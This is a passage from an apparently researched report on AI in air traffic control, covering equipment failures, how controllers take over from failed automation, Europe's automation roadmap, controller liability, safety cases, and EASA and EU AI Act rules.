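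Controllers still had a traffic picture during the British failure, but telecommunications failures can take away both the picture and the means of acting on it. In 2025, outages at the FAA's approach control facility in Philadelphia affected both radar and communications, according to PhillyVoice's *What caused the FAA to ground flights heading to the Philly airport* (2026). The facility also handles traffic for Newark, near New York, and the outages repeatedly disrupted flights there that spring.

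Without radar or radio, a controller cannot see where aircraft are going or tell them to turn. Pilots can still fly their last clearance, look outside and follow TCAS advisories. An AI system in the same building would also receive no positions and be unable to send instructions, however good its sensor fusion. A system in another building might still receive surveillance data from a separate source, but it would also need a separate radio link to the aircraft.

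The instructions that aircraft received before the failure therefore matter a great deal. If a controller or an AI agent has ensured separation in the way the NATS college teaches, aircraft stay apart during the outage without further instructions. This suggests that an AI's habits before a failure could do more for safety than anything it can do during one.

The facility failed again on 21 September 2026. Ryan's *Telecom Failure Disrupts Northeast Air Traffic* (2026) attributed the outage to a failed primary circuit and a severed backup line. The Los Angeles Times' *Flights disrupted across the U.S. Northeast due to technical problems* (2026) reported that the FAA had two lines carrying data in and out, and that it discovered the break in the backup only when the system tried to switch over. A construction crew in New Jersey had cut the backup line.

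A ground stop for flights to Philadelphia began at about 9:48 a.m. PhillyVoice reported that normal service started to return there and at LaGuardia at about 2:45 p.m. Newark went about eight hours without commercial arrivals. By night, airlines had delayed or cancelled about 9,500 flights and diverted more than 100, according to Travel Noire's *How A Cut Fiber-Optic Cable Helped Disrupt Thousands Of Flights Across America*. Crews had repaired the lines by that evening, according to *Flights disrupted across the US Northeast due to technical problems* (Funk, 2026).

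The two breaks had separate causes, so the lines did not fail together as the British computers did. The problem was that nobody knew about the second break. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford estimated that the cable would take 13 hours to repair. Suppose a backup cable is cut once every five years. If engineers notice immediately and repair it in 13 hours, it is out of service 0.03% of the time. If they notice only at a monthly test, after it has been broken for 30 days, it is out of service 1.6% of the time and about 55 times as likely to be unavailable when the main line fails. Sending some live data over both lines continuously would reveal a break at once.

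Better prediction would not have helped at Philadelphia, because any tool there depended on the same lines. Flow managers elsewhere might have used AI to reroute or delay flights more efficiently. SMART began operating on the day of the outage, but only in the Washington area, and the Los Angeles Times found no apparent link between the two. The FAA's new communications network should provide more than one or two routes into each facility.

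Many other systems that such tools depend on are fragile. Travel Noire reported that the Government Accountability Office cited an FAA assessment that rated 51 of the agency's 138 air traffic control systems unsustainable and another 54 potentially unsustainable, together about three-quarters of the total. When these systems fail, an AI tool added to them is affected too, unless it has its own sources of data and power.

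### The recoveries that leave no report

Accident reports understate how well people cope, because investigators study the cases in which people failed to cope. If a controller notices a frozen symbol, asks the pilot for a position report and continues safely, there may be no public record of it.

Suppose controllers face 1,000 dangerous situations, recover from 990 and have accidents in ten. Investigators find that the controller was overloaded in eight of the ten. It is tempting to blame the workload, but that depends on how often controllers were overloaded when they recovered:

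| | If overloaded in 80% of recoveries | If overloaded in 20% of recoveries |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents when overloaded | 8 in 800 (1%) | 8 in 206 (3.9%) |
| Accidents when not overloaded | 2 in 200 (1%) | 2 in 794 (0.25%) |

The ten accident reports would be identical whether workload made no difference, as in the first column, or made an accident about 15 times as likely, as in the second.

The bias also affects judgements about AI. Reviewers can count the past accidents that an AI warning might have prevented, but they cannot count the accidents that AI would have caused, because those have not happened. An example would be a collision after a false alert sent one aircraft towards another. Hindsight makes the bias worse. A reader who knows that two aircraft collided will see the alert in Karlsruhe as decisive, but a controller at work does not know the outcome, and on most days such an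 alert is not followed by an accident.

In May 2001, a controller working a sector alone at Zurich misjudged the separation needed for one aircraft to cross another's altitude. The aircraft came closer than the rules allow, but someone recognised the conflict and there was no accident. The event is on record because the same controller was later on duty, also alone, during the Überlingen accident. The BFU compared the two events and noted that no second controller was there to catch the error in either, and that the value of the conflict alert was apparent. This suggests that the alert helped in 2001, when it was presumably working, though traffic and telephones also differed.

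The company discussed the 2001 incident with the controller for 30 minutes and kept no record of what they said. It also added a scale bar to the radar displays to help controllers judge distances. On the night of the accident, the fallback mode had removed the scale bar along with the visual alert.

Researchers can reduce the bias by starting from a complete set of warnings instead of a set of accidents. The American study of 497 conflict alerts did this with recorded radar tracks. A provider that introduces AI could likewise record every occurrence of a degraded mode, including those in which a controller noticed the problem and nothing else happened.

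## How people can take over when the AI fails

Interviews can record some recoveries that never reach an accident report. Shorrock and Straeter (2004), in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM*, drew on interviews with 30 staff at European control centres about equipment failures. The equipment was conventional, and much of it has since changed, but a controller whose AI fails still has to do the same jobs: notice the fault, work out what still functions, rebuild a picture of the traffic, stop more aircraft from arriving and separate those already there. Only then can anyone bring the AI back. The order can vary, because people often contain a problem before they understand it.

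### Noticing the fault

At one centre, a yellow cross appeared over the radar display when the picture froze. A dead radio or telephone line often gave no warning, and controllers found out when they tried to use it. When flight data was late, controllers only gradually began to suspect it. Swapped labels were among the hardest faults to notice. If the software swapped the labels of two aircraft, the controller might realise only when the wrong aircraft seemed to obey an instruction.

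If an AI system stops altogether, designers can have the display mark the failure, for example with a yellow cross. But a conflict detector that has silently stopped looks the same as one that has found no conflicts. The display could show when the detector last completed a calculation. Software could also feed it an artificial conflict every minute, hidden from the controller, and raise an alarm if the detector misses it. Neither check would reveal an AI that is working correctly but receiving false aircraft positions. To catch that, the control room needs an independent display with its own radar feed and tracker. Preferably, software would also compare the two pictures, since a busy controller will seldom look at a second screen.

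According to Shorrock and Straeter, engineers receive alarms for most types of failure, so the controller's first warning may be a telephone call from the engineers. At Überlingen, the technicians knew about the degraded mode, but the controller did not know which functions he had lost.

### Working out what still functions

The staff in the interviews described a sensible division of work, in which the controller decides whether the data are fit to use and the engineers diagnose the fault. If an AI that proposes headings has crashed but the tracker is working, the controller can keep using the traffic display. If the tracker has received false positions, both the proposals and the display are suspect. The controller can then ask pilots where they are, or ask one to press the transponder's identification button, which highlights that aircraft on the screen.

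A message such as "AI degraded" leaves the controller to work out what has failed, what still works and what to do. "Conflict detection off; positions normal; keep 5 miles" would be much more useful. The *Report of the Joint Cognitive Human Machines System working group* (2026) from IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, calls for clear modes, fallback procedures and interfaces that help controllers take tasks back quickly.

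A partial failure can be harder to manage than a complete one. If the AI still handles 12 of 15 aircraft, the controller has to remember which three it has dropped and check whether its plans for the other 12 take those three into account. Switching the AI off entirely may be safer if the controller can manage all 15 aircraft.

### Rebuilding the picture in two minutes

Edwards and Lee warn in *Towards Designing Graceful Degradation into Trajectory Based Operations*, their review of research for NASA, that a controller who has been out of the loop needs time to build up a picture of the traffic, find the problems and form a plan. The controller may have little time to do this.

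Suppose an AI that has been separating traffic fails when two aircraft at the same height are 40 nautical miles apart and flying head-on. They close at 960 knots, or 16 miles a minute, so they will reach the 5-mile minimum separation in 131 seconds. If it takes 20 seconds for the alert to appear and the controller to notice it, 60 seconds for the controller to work out where the traffic is, and 40 seconds to give an instruction and for the aircraft to turn, 11 seconds remain.

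These times are assumed rather than measured, and small changes in them determine whether the controller acts in time. A controller who needs 72 seconds to rebuild a mental picture of the traffic is too late, and one who needs three minutes would have to start while the aircraft were still 69 miles apart.

The turn is the most optimistic part of the calculation, because the aircraft keep approaching each other during and after it. At this speed, an airliner banked at 25 degrees takes about 28 seconds to turn through 30 degrees. If both aircraft start turning right 12 seconds after the controller begins to speak, they will pass nearly 6 miles apart. If only one turns, they will pass about 3 miles apart and lose separation, even though the controller kept to the schedule. A descent of 1,000 feet at 2,000 feet a minute takes about as long as the turn and needs only one aircraft to respond, but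 the controller must first check that the airspace below it is clear.

Designers can shorten the 60 seconds by saving the AI's last plan and listing which instructions the AI has sent, which ones pilots have acknowledged and which are still to be sent. The plan may be faulty, so it is a better guide to what the aircraft are about to do than to what they should do. A second controller can help by reading out which aircraft need attention. The 131-second deadline would not exist if the AI had ensured separation before it failed.

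Shorrock and Straeter describe a 2001 study in which Low and Donohoe simulated failures over three days on two London terminal sectors with medium to high traffic. In one failure, the display stopped showing aircraft callsigns and heights. Controllers then searched more slowly, and their attention narrowed to the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick. In the other, the radar picture disappeared, and for a while controllers kept scanning the blank screen as before. Their knowledge of where the aircraft were became less accurate as the failures went on.

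Those controllers had been directing the traffic themselves until the failure. Someone who had been monitoring an AI might start with a weaker mental picture of the traffic, and would also lose it over time if the display were blank.

### Stopping new traffic

*Joint Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management via Answer Set Programming* (2026) points out that the number of aircraft a sector can handle depends partly on the automation in use, staff competence, and temporary effects such as thunderstorms. A provider that raises a sector's limit because its controllers have AI is therefore relying on the AI to keep working. Edwards and Lee ask whether a controller could safely manage the extra traffic by hand when only the automation made it safe to add.

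Suppose a sector can hold 20 aircraft with AI but only 14 without it. If the AI fails when the sector is full, there are six aircraft too many. If each aircraft takes 15 minutes to cross and the traffic is evenly spaced, one leaves every 45 seconds. If the neighbouring sectors stop sending traffic at once, the number falls to 14 in four and a half minutes. If they need three minutes to stop, new arrivals replace the departures during that time, and the sector is over its limit for seven and a half minutes. During the first few of those minutes, the controller is also rebuilding a mental picture of the traffic.

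When the AI fails in one sector, neighbouring sectors have to keep the aircraft they would have handed over, for instance in holding patterns, which works if they have room. But if ten sectors depend on the same AI, they all fail together with a total of 60 aircraft too many, and no neighbour can take them. A failure confined to one sector is therefore a poor test of the fallback for a system that serves a whole centre.

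Flow managers can also hold departures on the ground. *System Wide Events*, a guide for controllers, advises providers to be ready to open extra sectors, bring in more staff for short rotations, and plan other routes and airports for diversions. In the single-sector example, a spare team that takes ten minutes to reach its desks arrives after the surplus has gone. Such a team is more useful in a long failure, when controllers tire, or in one that affects many sectors, when the surplus has nowhere to go.

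### Separating the aircraft that remain

If only the AI has failed, radar still shows the aircraft and the controller can usually keep the normal 5-mile minimum. If surveillance has failed too, the controller must use procedural separation, which relies on assigned heights, routes and the times when pilots report passing known points. Procedural separation needs far more space. At 480 knots, an aircraft flying ten minutes behind another is 80 miles behind it, 16 times the radar minimum.

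Vertical separation is much quicker to set up, but there are not enough levels for every aircraft. There are 13 levels at 1,000-foot intervals between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, so a controller with 14 aircraft in a sector would have to put at least two on the same level and find another way to keep them apart. This is a strong reason to reduce traffic before surveillance becomes doubtful, if there is any warning.

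Every method depends on talking to the pilots, so control centres have backup radios. Backups also depend on details. During a period of light traffic, one centre in the interviews lost 60 communication lines for six to eight hours, including its telephone lines to airports and its backup radio frequencies. Controllers could have dialled the airports directly, but they had always used preset buttons and did not have the numbers until supervisors handed them out.

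If an AI sends its own instructions to the cockpit, the controller also needs a way to stop it from sending more. Otherwise, the controller could radio an aircraft to descend, and the aircraft could then receive a delayed AI message to climb. Someone else needs to watch the rest of the sector. One interviewee said that routine traffic is easy to neglect when a conflict coincides with a technical failure.

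### Restoring service

Some failures end before anyone has to take over. One centre lost all radar for 100 seconds early one morning without any effect on its service. At others, a lost flight data link often restored itself within a minute.

Restoring the system quickly can still add to the workload. In the London simulations, controllers searched more and faster after the aircraft labels came back than they had before the failure, presumably because they had to check everything again. The restored AI may also be missing instructions given during the outage. If the controller gave three headings by radio and nobody entered them, the AI will predict that those aircraft are still on their old routes. It is safer to enter the changes first, then run the AI without acting on its recommendations and compare them with what the controller does.

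The traffic limit should rise last and in steps, because a second failure at 20 aircraft would be as bad as the first. Delaying the increase prolongs the disruption. In the example, a limit of 14 aircraft lets 56 through an hour instead of 80, so a two-hour failure leaves up to 48 flights waiting. If demand afterwards is 70 an hour, even the full limit leaves room for only ten extra flights an hour, and the backlog takes nearly five hours to clear. Managers will be under pressure to restore the AI before engineers know why it failed.

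### An oversight template without a field trial

A takeover is easier if people have agreed beforehand who may switch the AI off. *Keeping an Eye on AI* provides a template for writing this down. For each AI system, the template records who monitors it, what signals they receive, how they assess risk and what they can do. The paper, which grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, fills in the template for hiring, insulin delivery, medical diagnosis and air traffic control.

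The air traffic appendix divides oversight into three layers. Controllers and supervisors work in the real-time layer. In the systemic layer, engineers, developers and experienced controllers look for patterns in logs and incident reports. In the third layer, auditors and safety staff check that the organisation follows the rules. The layers are useful because one controller may see only part of a problem. If 30 controllers each notice one odd climb prediction a month, each may dismiss it, but someone who reads all the reports will see 30 of them.

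The main failures in the appendix are wrong input data, wrong predictions, and solutions that resolve one conflict but create another. The AI may also lack information that the controller has, or disrupt how a team divides its work. The controller can accept the AI's advice, modify it, reject it, or check with a pilot or colleague. If the risk is high, controllers or supervisors can disable particular functions and work manually.

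According to the appendix, oversight can fail if controllers are overloaded or if it is unclear whether the controller or the supervisor is responsible. Both have authority to disable a faulty system, so each might wait for the other. A provider would need to specify who does what, for example that the controller switches off the AI and the supervisor then calls the neighbouring sectors.

The template gives no times for these steps. According to the paper, people need enough awareness of the situation to take over safely. This conflicts with the appendix, which describes AI that works autonomously so that controllers don't have to simulate flight paths in their heads. That mental simulation is much of what a controller needs in the 60 seconds after a failure.

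The study reports that the template clarified responsibilities in all four cases and revealed risks that people might have overlooked. This is the researchers' own judgement of an exercise on paper. They did not test whether a control room using the template recovered from failures any faster.

### Failure analysis of an imaginary runway scheduler

Larwood and colleagues, engineers at Synoptix, examined a single decision in much finer detail. They invented an AI aid, inspired by the Birmingham fuel emergency, that recommends where in the landing order to place an aircraft that makes an unplanned request to land.

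This method treats the controller and the AI as two decision-makers, each repeating a loop of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, possibly at very different speeds. The analyst draws both loops and marks every point where information passes between them. At each point, the analyst asks whether the output could be inaccurate, systematically biased, inconsistent for the same input, or very sensitive to small changes. The analyst also asks how the AI handles uncertainty and whether it copes with conditions at the limits of what it was designed for, then traces each possible failure to its causes and effects.

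The published example has three main failures: the recommended order keeps changing, the controller cannot understand it, or the controller cannot understand it quickly enough. Even a correct recommendation can therefore fail. Larwood and colleagues trace the problem to unusual data and small changes in the input. Its effects depend on the controller, who may start to ignore the aid (disuse) or follow it without understanding it (misuse).

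Suppose two landing orders differ by only ten seconds of total delay, and each new wind report reverses their ranking. The display would switch between them while the controller was trying to act on one. Engineers can prevent this with a form of hysteresis, requiring a new order to save at least a minute before it replaces the old one. The rule would need an exception for emergencies, because otherwise it could keep an outdated order in place when an aircraft declares that it is short of fuel.

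Larwood and colleagues also suggest warning the controller when conditions approach the limits of what the AI was designed to handle, though they acknowledge that this may be hard to detect. Another suggestion is to watch for unusual patterns in how controllers accept the AI's recommendations. For instance, a sudden rise in acceptance during a storm could mean that the advice was excellent or that controllers had no time to check it.

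The analysis needs few resources and can begin before anyone has built the system. But the scheduler is fictional, the paper shows only some of the interactions, and it includes no probabilities or controllers, so it can't establish which failures matter most. Researchers could gather some of this evidence in a simulator, for example by making the recommended order unstable without warning and seeing whether controllers ignore it, follow it or lose time trying to understand it.

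### Europe's automation roadmap

Both analyses assume that a capable person will be ready to step in. Whether that will still be true in 20 years depends on what controllers do in the meantime. The SESAR Joint Undertaking's roadmap gives people four successive roles, on a different scale from EASA's levels of AI.

| Level | Human role | Division of work | Target date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Enhanced decision-maker | Automation shows all the feasible options; the human makes every decision | |
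| 2 | Director | Automation calculates the best solution; the human can improve it and has the final say | 2035 |
| 3 | Supervisor | The human decides which aircraft or tasks to give to automation, and can override it | |
| 4 | Safeguarder | Automation runs by itself under human supervision and suggests a lower level when it nears its design limits | 2045, for certain phases of flight |

The target for 2030 is still level 0, with AI gradually starting to support flow management, control and airport processes. Even level 2 would be a large change. According to *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The closest is ARGOS, a EUROCONTROL prototype that is not yet in service and uses hand-written rules rather than the latest AI techniques. The dispute over lost skill is therefore mostly about future systems, and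 nobody can yet measure their effect on a controller's skill over a career.

Under the roadmap, people handle the situations that are too complex for machines, but automation is meant to take on more of these over time. By 2045, it should handle both normal and abnormal situations in some phases of flight. SESAR also promises to involve controllers early in the design, keep the AI's output interpretable and revise training so that staff keep the skills they need.

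The weak point is the return of control from level 4 to a person. The system has to detect that it is nearing its limits and then alert a person to step in. It may do this when a storm closes half a sector, because the storm is visible in the data, but it would probably fail to do so if the aircraft positions were false and plausible.

SESAR also expects controllers' qualifications to depend more on operating the system and less on knowing particular sectors. More people could then work any given desk, which would make it easier to find a spare controller. But if the system fails, the spare controller may not know where local traffic usually conflicts or which neighbouring sector can take a diversion.

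### IFATCA's objection

IFATCA rejects what it calls a "left over" strategy, which automates routine work and hands rare, complex situations back to people. It argues that controllers need continuous practice in planning, monitoring traffic and resolving conflicts to adapt to unexpected events. It therefore wants AI to supply information and recommendations while controllers stay in the core control loop. It sees the most potential for AI in improving predictions and processing speech and images.

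The experiments with failed automation partly support this position. People who still chose their own actions tended to recover better, though most participants were students. IFATCA's documents contain professional judgement and references to research, but no measurements of lost skill. Controllers may be right about their work, but they also have an interest in remaining necessary, which is a reason to test the claim.

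Keeping a controller in the loop does not guarantee a good result either. At Birmingham, a controller who was fully in control had too much to do and missed a chance to give priority to an emergency. In *Cognitive Resilience and Human-AI Teaming in Air Traffic Control*, Torsi, Bonelli and colleagues argue for a closer partnership, in which AI continuously monitors the whole airspace and people contribute judgement when information is incomplete. They report preliminary tests of CODA, the system that gives tasks to an AI assistant according to the controller's workload. With CODA, controllers handling dense traffic felt their workload was lower and detected conflicts faster.

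These results show that having the assistant helps, but not that people can manage without it. Torsi and colleagues acknowledge that trusting AI too much can erode skill over time.

IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) concedes that some of the fading skills of air traffic controllers (ATCOs) may stop mattering, as others did after radar arrived, although it is very hard to say which. One test is whether the fallback for a failed AI needs the skill. If the fallback is a person with a radar display, that person must be able to find and resolve conflicts unaided. If it is a second, independent automated system, controllers might need that skill less, but someone would first have to show that the two systems do not fail together.

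### The price of staying in practice

IFATCA's policy is that when tools fail, controllers should always have the capacity to manage their area safely. The simplest way to comply is to keep the sector at 14 aircraft even when the AI is working, but this gives up 24 flights an hour. With four busy hours a day, that is about 35,000 flights a year, while one three-hour AI failure a year would delay or divert only 72.

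A provider that considered only delay would therefore always prefer the limit of 20. The case for a lower limit depends on whether a controller can keep 20 aircraft safe during the few minutes before the number falls, which simulator trials could test. If 20 proved too many, the provider could try 17, which would leave only three aircraft too many after a failure. That excess would clear in under three minutes if the neighbours immediately stopped sending traffic.

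Occasional practice without AI would reduce average capacity much less than a permanent cut would. If controllers worked without AI for one hour in 20, and the sector's capacity fell by 30% during that hour, the average loss would be 1.5%. There would be no loss if they practised when the sector had 14 aircraft or fewer anyway. But practice in quiet hours does not prepare anyone to take over 20 aircraft, so controllers would also need to rehearse sudden failures in a simulator. IFATCA wants at least one refresher course a year that does not affect a controller's right to work. One extra training day in 200 working days takes up 0.5% of staff time.

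The provider also has to keep the figure of 14 up to date. If skills fade and a controller can now manage only 12 aircraft by hand, a failure leaves eight too many, and removing them takes at least six minutes. IFATCA says that a provider that does not pay for the training should reduce traffic to match the lower skill level when the system fails. The provider would have to measure that level regularly with the AI switched off, because it can't be judged from performance with the AI on.

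Cutting staff to save money can undo these precautions. An area sector often has two controllers, and IFATCA warns that replacing one with an AI assistant would remove the conversation that keeps both alert. It would also leave one person to keep aircraft separated and telephone neighbouring sectors after a failure. Sharing a spare controller among several sectors would cost less than having a second person at every desk, but if the AI they all use failed, they would all need that controller at once.

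### Who is liable

IFATCA's policy is that a controller's responsibility should fall in proportion to the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. It wants designers, manufacturers, regulators and service providers to share responsibility according to what each knows and controls. The principle is reasonable, since a controller cannot inspect a neural network's training data. *Keeping an Eye on AI* likewise warns that human overseers can become scapegoats for failures that began with the designers or the organisation.

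The hardest case is when a controller rejects the AI's advice. Under IFATCA's policy, a controller who follows an automated resolution and loses separation is not responsible. But if a controller ignores advice they believe is wrong and then loses separation, IFATCA expects they would almost certainly be liable in practice, even if following the advice was optional. A controller who doubts the advice would therefore have a legal reason to follow it, which defeats the purpose of oversight. IFATCA's policy adds to this incentive by protecting controllers who follow bad advice.

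A fairer rule would protect both decisions if the controller acted reasonably on the information available. Aviation already has a similar principle, called just culture, which separates honest mistakes from gross negligence. IFATCA thinks those terms need new definitions for work with AI. National courts will make the final decision, so a federation's policy gives controllers limited protection.

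IFATCA says that until responsibilities are clear, controllers should be free not to use an AI tool. This would protect individuals but make capacity hard to plan. If half the controllers on a shift declined to use it, some sectors could handle 20 aircraft and others only 14.

A takeover also raises the question of when responsibility passes back to the controller. In the 40-mile example, the AI allowed the conflict to develop and then failed, leaving the controller 11 seconds to spare. IFATCA's formula bases responsibility on the level of automation and the controller's ability to intervene. Once the AI is off, the level of automation is zero, which makes the controller fully responsible, but the limited ability to intervene suggests much less responsibility. A tamper-proof log of when the AI failed, when the alert appeared and what the controller could see would help investigators decide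 between the two. The log should also include the traffic limit that managers had set, because taking over 20 aircraft is much harder than taking over 14.

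## What evidence regulators ask for

A provider that lets a sector hold 20 aircraft because its controllers have AI must be able to justify that number to a regulator. Providers usually do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Regulation (EU) 2017/373, the main European rulebook for air traffic services, similarly requires a provider that changes its systems to produce a complete, documented and valid argument that the change will meet its safety criteria and continue to meet them. This applies to AI as it does to a new radar, but the regulation does not specify what would make such an argument valid for a neural network. EASA published its first guidance on that question in December 2021 and was still turning it into rules in late 2026.

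### A safety case for a conflict-warning tool

Take an imaginary tool that warns an area controller when a machine-learning model predicts that two aircraft will lose separation. It would be Level 1A on EASA's scale, because it adds information and leaves every decision to the controller. A very short safety case might look like this:

| Part | What the provider states | Where unusual situations and degraded modes enter |
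|---|---|---|
| Intended function | The tool warns up to eight minutes before a predicted loss of separation and gives no instructions | The existing safety net stays in place and must work when the tool is off |
| Operational domain | Airliners in cruise, climb or normal descent, with at least two independent surveillance sources | Emergency descents and single-source surveillance fall outside, so someone or something has to detect them |
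| Hazards | Missed, late or false warnings; a tool that stops silently | One false position can cause a missed warning for one pair of aircraft and a false warning for another |
| Data | Two years of recorded traffic, with whole days kept back for testing | Recordings contain few emergencies, so engineers add simulated ones and report them separately |
| Model tests | Miss and false-alarm rates for each type of conflict | Separate results for storms, missing reports and slowly drifting positions |
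| Human role | The controller keeps searching the traffic and judges every warning | Simulator trials in which the tool misses a conflict without notice |
| Fallback | The controller works without the tool at a lower traffic limit | A trial in which the tool stops while the sector is full |
| Monitoring | The provider logs every warning and response, and replays the traffic to find missed conflicts | An alarm when the inputs no longer resemble the training data, and a named person who switches the tool off |

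A provider can make this argument look stronger by narrowing the operational domain, the stated conditions within which the system is designed and shown to work. If emergency descents are outside the domain, the model does not have to pass any test on them. But an airliner can still lose cabin pressure, so the provider has to show that the software or the controller will notice when an aircraft has left the domain, and that the controller can keep it separated from other traffic without the tool. An emergency descent is easy to detect from the aircraft's height, but a slowly drifting satellite position is harder to detect, and excluding it from the domain does not reduce the risk.

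EASA's guidelines depend on the operational domain but give developers no method for defining it, so *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026), from the German Aerospace Center, proposes one.

The human role is the easiest part of the case to get wrong. The experiments with imperfect aids give reason to doubt that controllers search as carefully with a tool as without one. Suppose a controller without the tool overlooks 1 conflict in 10,000, and the tool misses 1 in 100. A provider that assumes equal care might multiply the two rates and claim that only 1 conflict in a million will escape both. The invented figures below show what happens if controllers who rely on the tool instead overlook 1 in 1,000 of the conflicts it misses.

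| Situation | Share of conflicts the tool misses | Share of these the controller also overlooks | Conflicts nobody notices, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | All | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| Tool working, controller as careful as before | 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| Tool working, controller relying on it | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| Degraded data, controller still relying on it | 30% | 1 in 1,000 | 300 |

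With good data, the tool is a large improvement, though only a tenth of what the provider claimed. With degraded data, the results are three times worse than with no tool. At a miss rate of 10%, the tool is no better or worse than having none. If data are degraded 1% of the time, the average is about 13 unnoticed conflicts per million, so a safety case that gives only the average would hide the danger of using the tool with degraded data.

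Switching the tool off automatically when data degrade would help, but not immediately. The figure returns to 100 only when controllers go back to searching the way they did before they had the tool.

### EASA's proposal and its Concept Papers

EASA is writing its AI rules in two steps. The first, NPA 2025-07, is a notice of proposed amendment dated 10 November 2025 that sets out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. The second, planned for 2026, is another notice that will build this general framework into the regulations for each part of aviation, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. EASA lists Regulation 2017/373 among the affected regulations, along with the rules on controllers' licences and on ground equipment. EASA's September 2026 list of recent work for Asia-Pacific regulators did not include the second notice. The specifications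 are therefore still a draft, and no air traffic regulation has been amended to put them into effect.

The Concept Papers are guidance and are not binding by themselves. EASA writes that Issue 02 "does not constitute at this stage definitive or detailed guidance", but adds that the agency may refer to the material in individual approval projects, so an applicant could still have to address it. EASA announced that the proposed Issue 03, a draft from June 2026, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. Issue 02 covers only machine learning, so the rules inside an agent like Hawk would have been outside its scope.

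Learning assurance is the main technical idea in all these documents. Engineers normally show that aviation software is correct by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. They can't do this with a neural network, because its behaviour comes from numbers adjusted during training. Learning assurance instead provides evidence that the data, training and testing produce the required behaviour. According to EASA, it includes robustness tests, a clear link to the safety assessment, and controls on how developers collect, select and label data.

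EASA's research project on machine learning approval, MLEAP, worked on methods for three parts of this evidence. The first is generalisation, or whether a model performs as well on new traffic as on its training data. The second is whether the data are complete and representative. The third is robustness, which for the conflict-warning tool would mean that a 50-metre position error does not make a warning disappear.

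Completeness is especially hard for degraded modes because conditions can occur in many combinations, some of them very rare. Suppose storms affect 5% of conflicts in the recordings, a missing radar 1%, and a full sector 10%. If these conditions are unrelated, all three coincide in 0.005% of cases, or five conflicts in 100,000. A developer cannot train or test a model on five examples. Storms also fill some sectors and sometimes knock out radars, so the combination is probably more common than this estimate, and the lack of examples is therefore more serious.

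EASA asks for explanations suited to the people who will use them. Issue 02 treats explanations for developers and investigators separately from operational explanations for the end user. Explanations for developers and investigators can run to many pages, but a controller with two minutes before a loss of separation needs a short message such as "AFR123 climbing through 350, radar only".

On abnormal operation, EASA suggests that regulators ask applicants whether their evidence covers "normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions", how they have dealt with alerts, override and training, and whether the expected human role is "realistic in normal and abnormal operations". These are the right questions, but none has a minimum standard for the answer, so one provider could offer a paragraph of written assurances and another the results of 50 surprise failures in a simulator.

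Override is also less useful for some tools than others. *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies*, from the drone-information site 120magl, illustrates the NPA's requirements with an assistant whose suggestions controllers can override instantly. This protects against bad suggestions but not against a conflict-warning tool that fails to issue a warning, because there is nothing to override.

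Issue 02 covers loss of the AI in a section on failure management and another on safety risk mitigation, which means extra protection against risks that the other evidence leaves open. Each section takes up about two pages, while learning assurance takes up 38. Page counts don't measure how strict the objectives are, but these are consistent with people in the field knowing more about documenting a data set than about testing a takeover. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* includes the risk of de-skilling in the ethics-based assessment, which it links to the training that organisations must adapt for AI.

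Once a system is approved, EASA expects organisations to detect declining performance and data drift, a gradual change in the inputs compared with the training data. This works well for common conditions but is slow for rare ones. A provider needs about 1,000 conflicts to tell a 2% miss rate from a 1% miss rate with reasonable confidence, because it then expects 20 misses instead of 10. With 50 sectors and one conflict an hour in each, that takes 20 hours. For conflicts in a degraded mode that is active 1% of the time, it takes 2,000 hours, or about 12 weeks, and the fault continues during that time.

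### Scaling the evidence to the risk

EASA wants the effort to match the risk and the degree of reliance on the AI. If staff fully and independently check everything an AI-based tool produces, the tool may need no qualification of its own. For example, a provider could use an unqualified model to label conflicts in old recordings if staff checked every label. If staff checked only one label in 50 and the provider trained a safety-related model on the rest, the exemption would no longer apply.

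According to 120magl, a secondary source, the NPA sorts hazards into five classes, from H1 for fatalities to H5 for no impact. It combines severity with likelihood to set an assurance level between AL2 and AL6. "Extremely improbable" means less than once in a billion hours. The site also lists what the proposal excludes, which is systems whose failure could be catastrophic, systems that continue to learn in service, and hybrid AI with a high safety impact.

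Whether the conflict-warning tool falls under the first exclusion depends on whether the controller can be relied on to catch conflicts it misses. A missed conflict can end in a collision, which is catastrophic. The provider would argue that the tool's own failure has only a moderate effect, because the controller, the safety net and TCAS all stand between a missed warning and a collision. This is reasonable if those defences are independent of the tool. If controllers have come to rely on the tool and false aircraft positions also affect the safety net, the provider has placed its tool in a lower risk class by counting on protection that may not be there. A regulator should therefore ask for evidence about human oversight before accepting the classification, because the classification determines what follows, including how much evidence the provider has to produce.

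### How the AI Act reaches air traffic control

Article 14 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design each system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard or override its output, and stop it. A controller needs roughly the same abilities, but Article 14 does not apply directly to air traffic control.

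The reason is in Article 2, which the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has just reworded. Only a few of the Act's provisions now cover high-risk AI in products governed by the laws in Section B of Annex I. They deal mainly with classification, real-world testing and amendments to other laws, and Article 14 is not among them. Section B's entry for civil aviation safety covers only unmanned aircraft and the equipment to control them, not the systems in an air traffic control centre. Annex III, a separate list of high-risk uses, includes road traffic but not air traffic.

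The Act affects controllers' tools through Europe's basic aviation law. Article 108 amends that law so that the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, into account when it adopts detailed rules on AI safety components. The 2026 amendments extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation law, including articles on controllers and their training.

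So the duty falls on the Commission, and it will affect providers only when new aviation rules appear. "Taken into account" is also weaker than "applied". That flexibility is useful for stop buttons. Under Article 14, a stop button should halt a system in a safe state, which makes sense for a factory robot. But if a controller stops an AI that is separating 20 aircraft, the aircraft keep flying, and the state is safe only if a person or another system can separate them. An aviation rule could require a way to hand over that work as well as a stop button.

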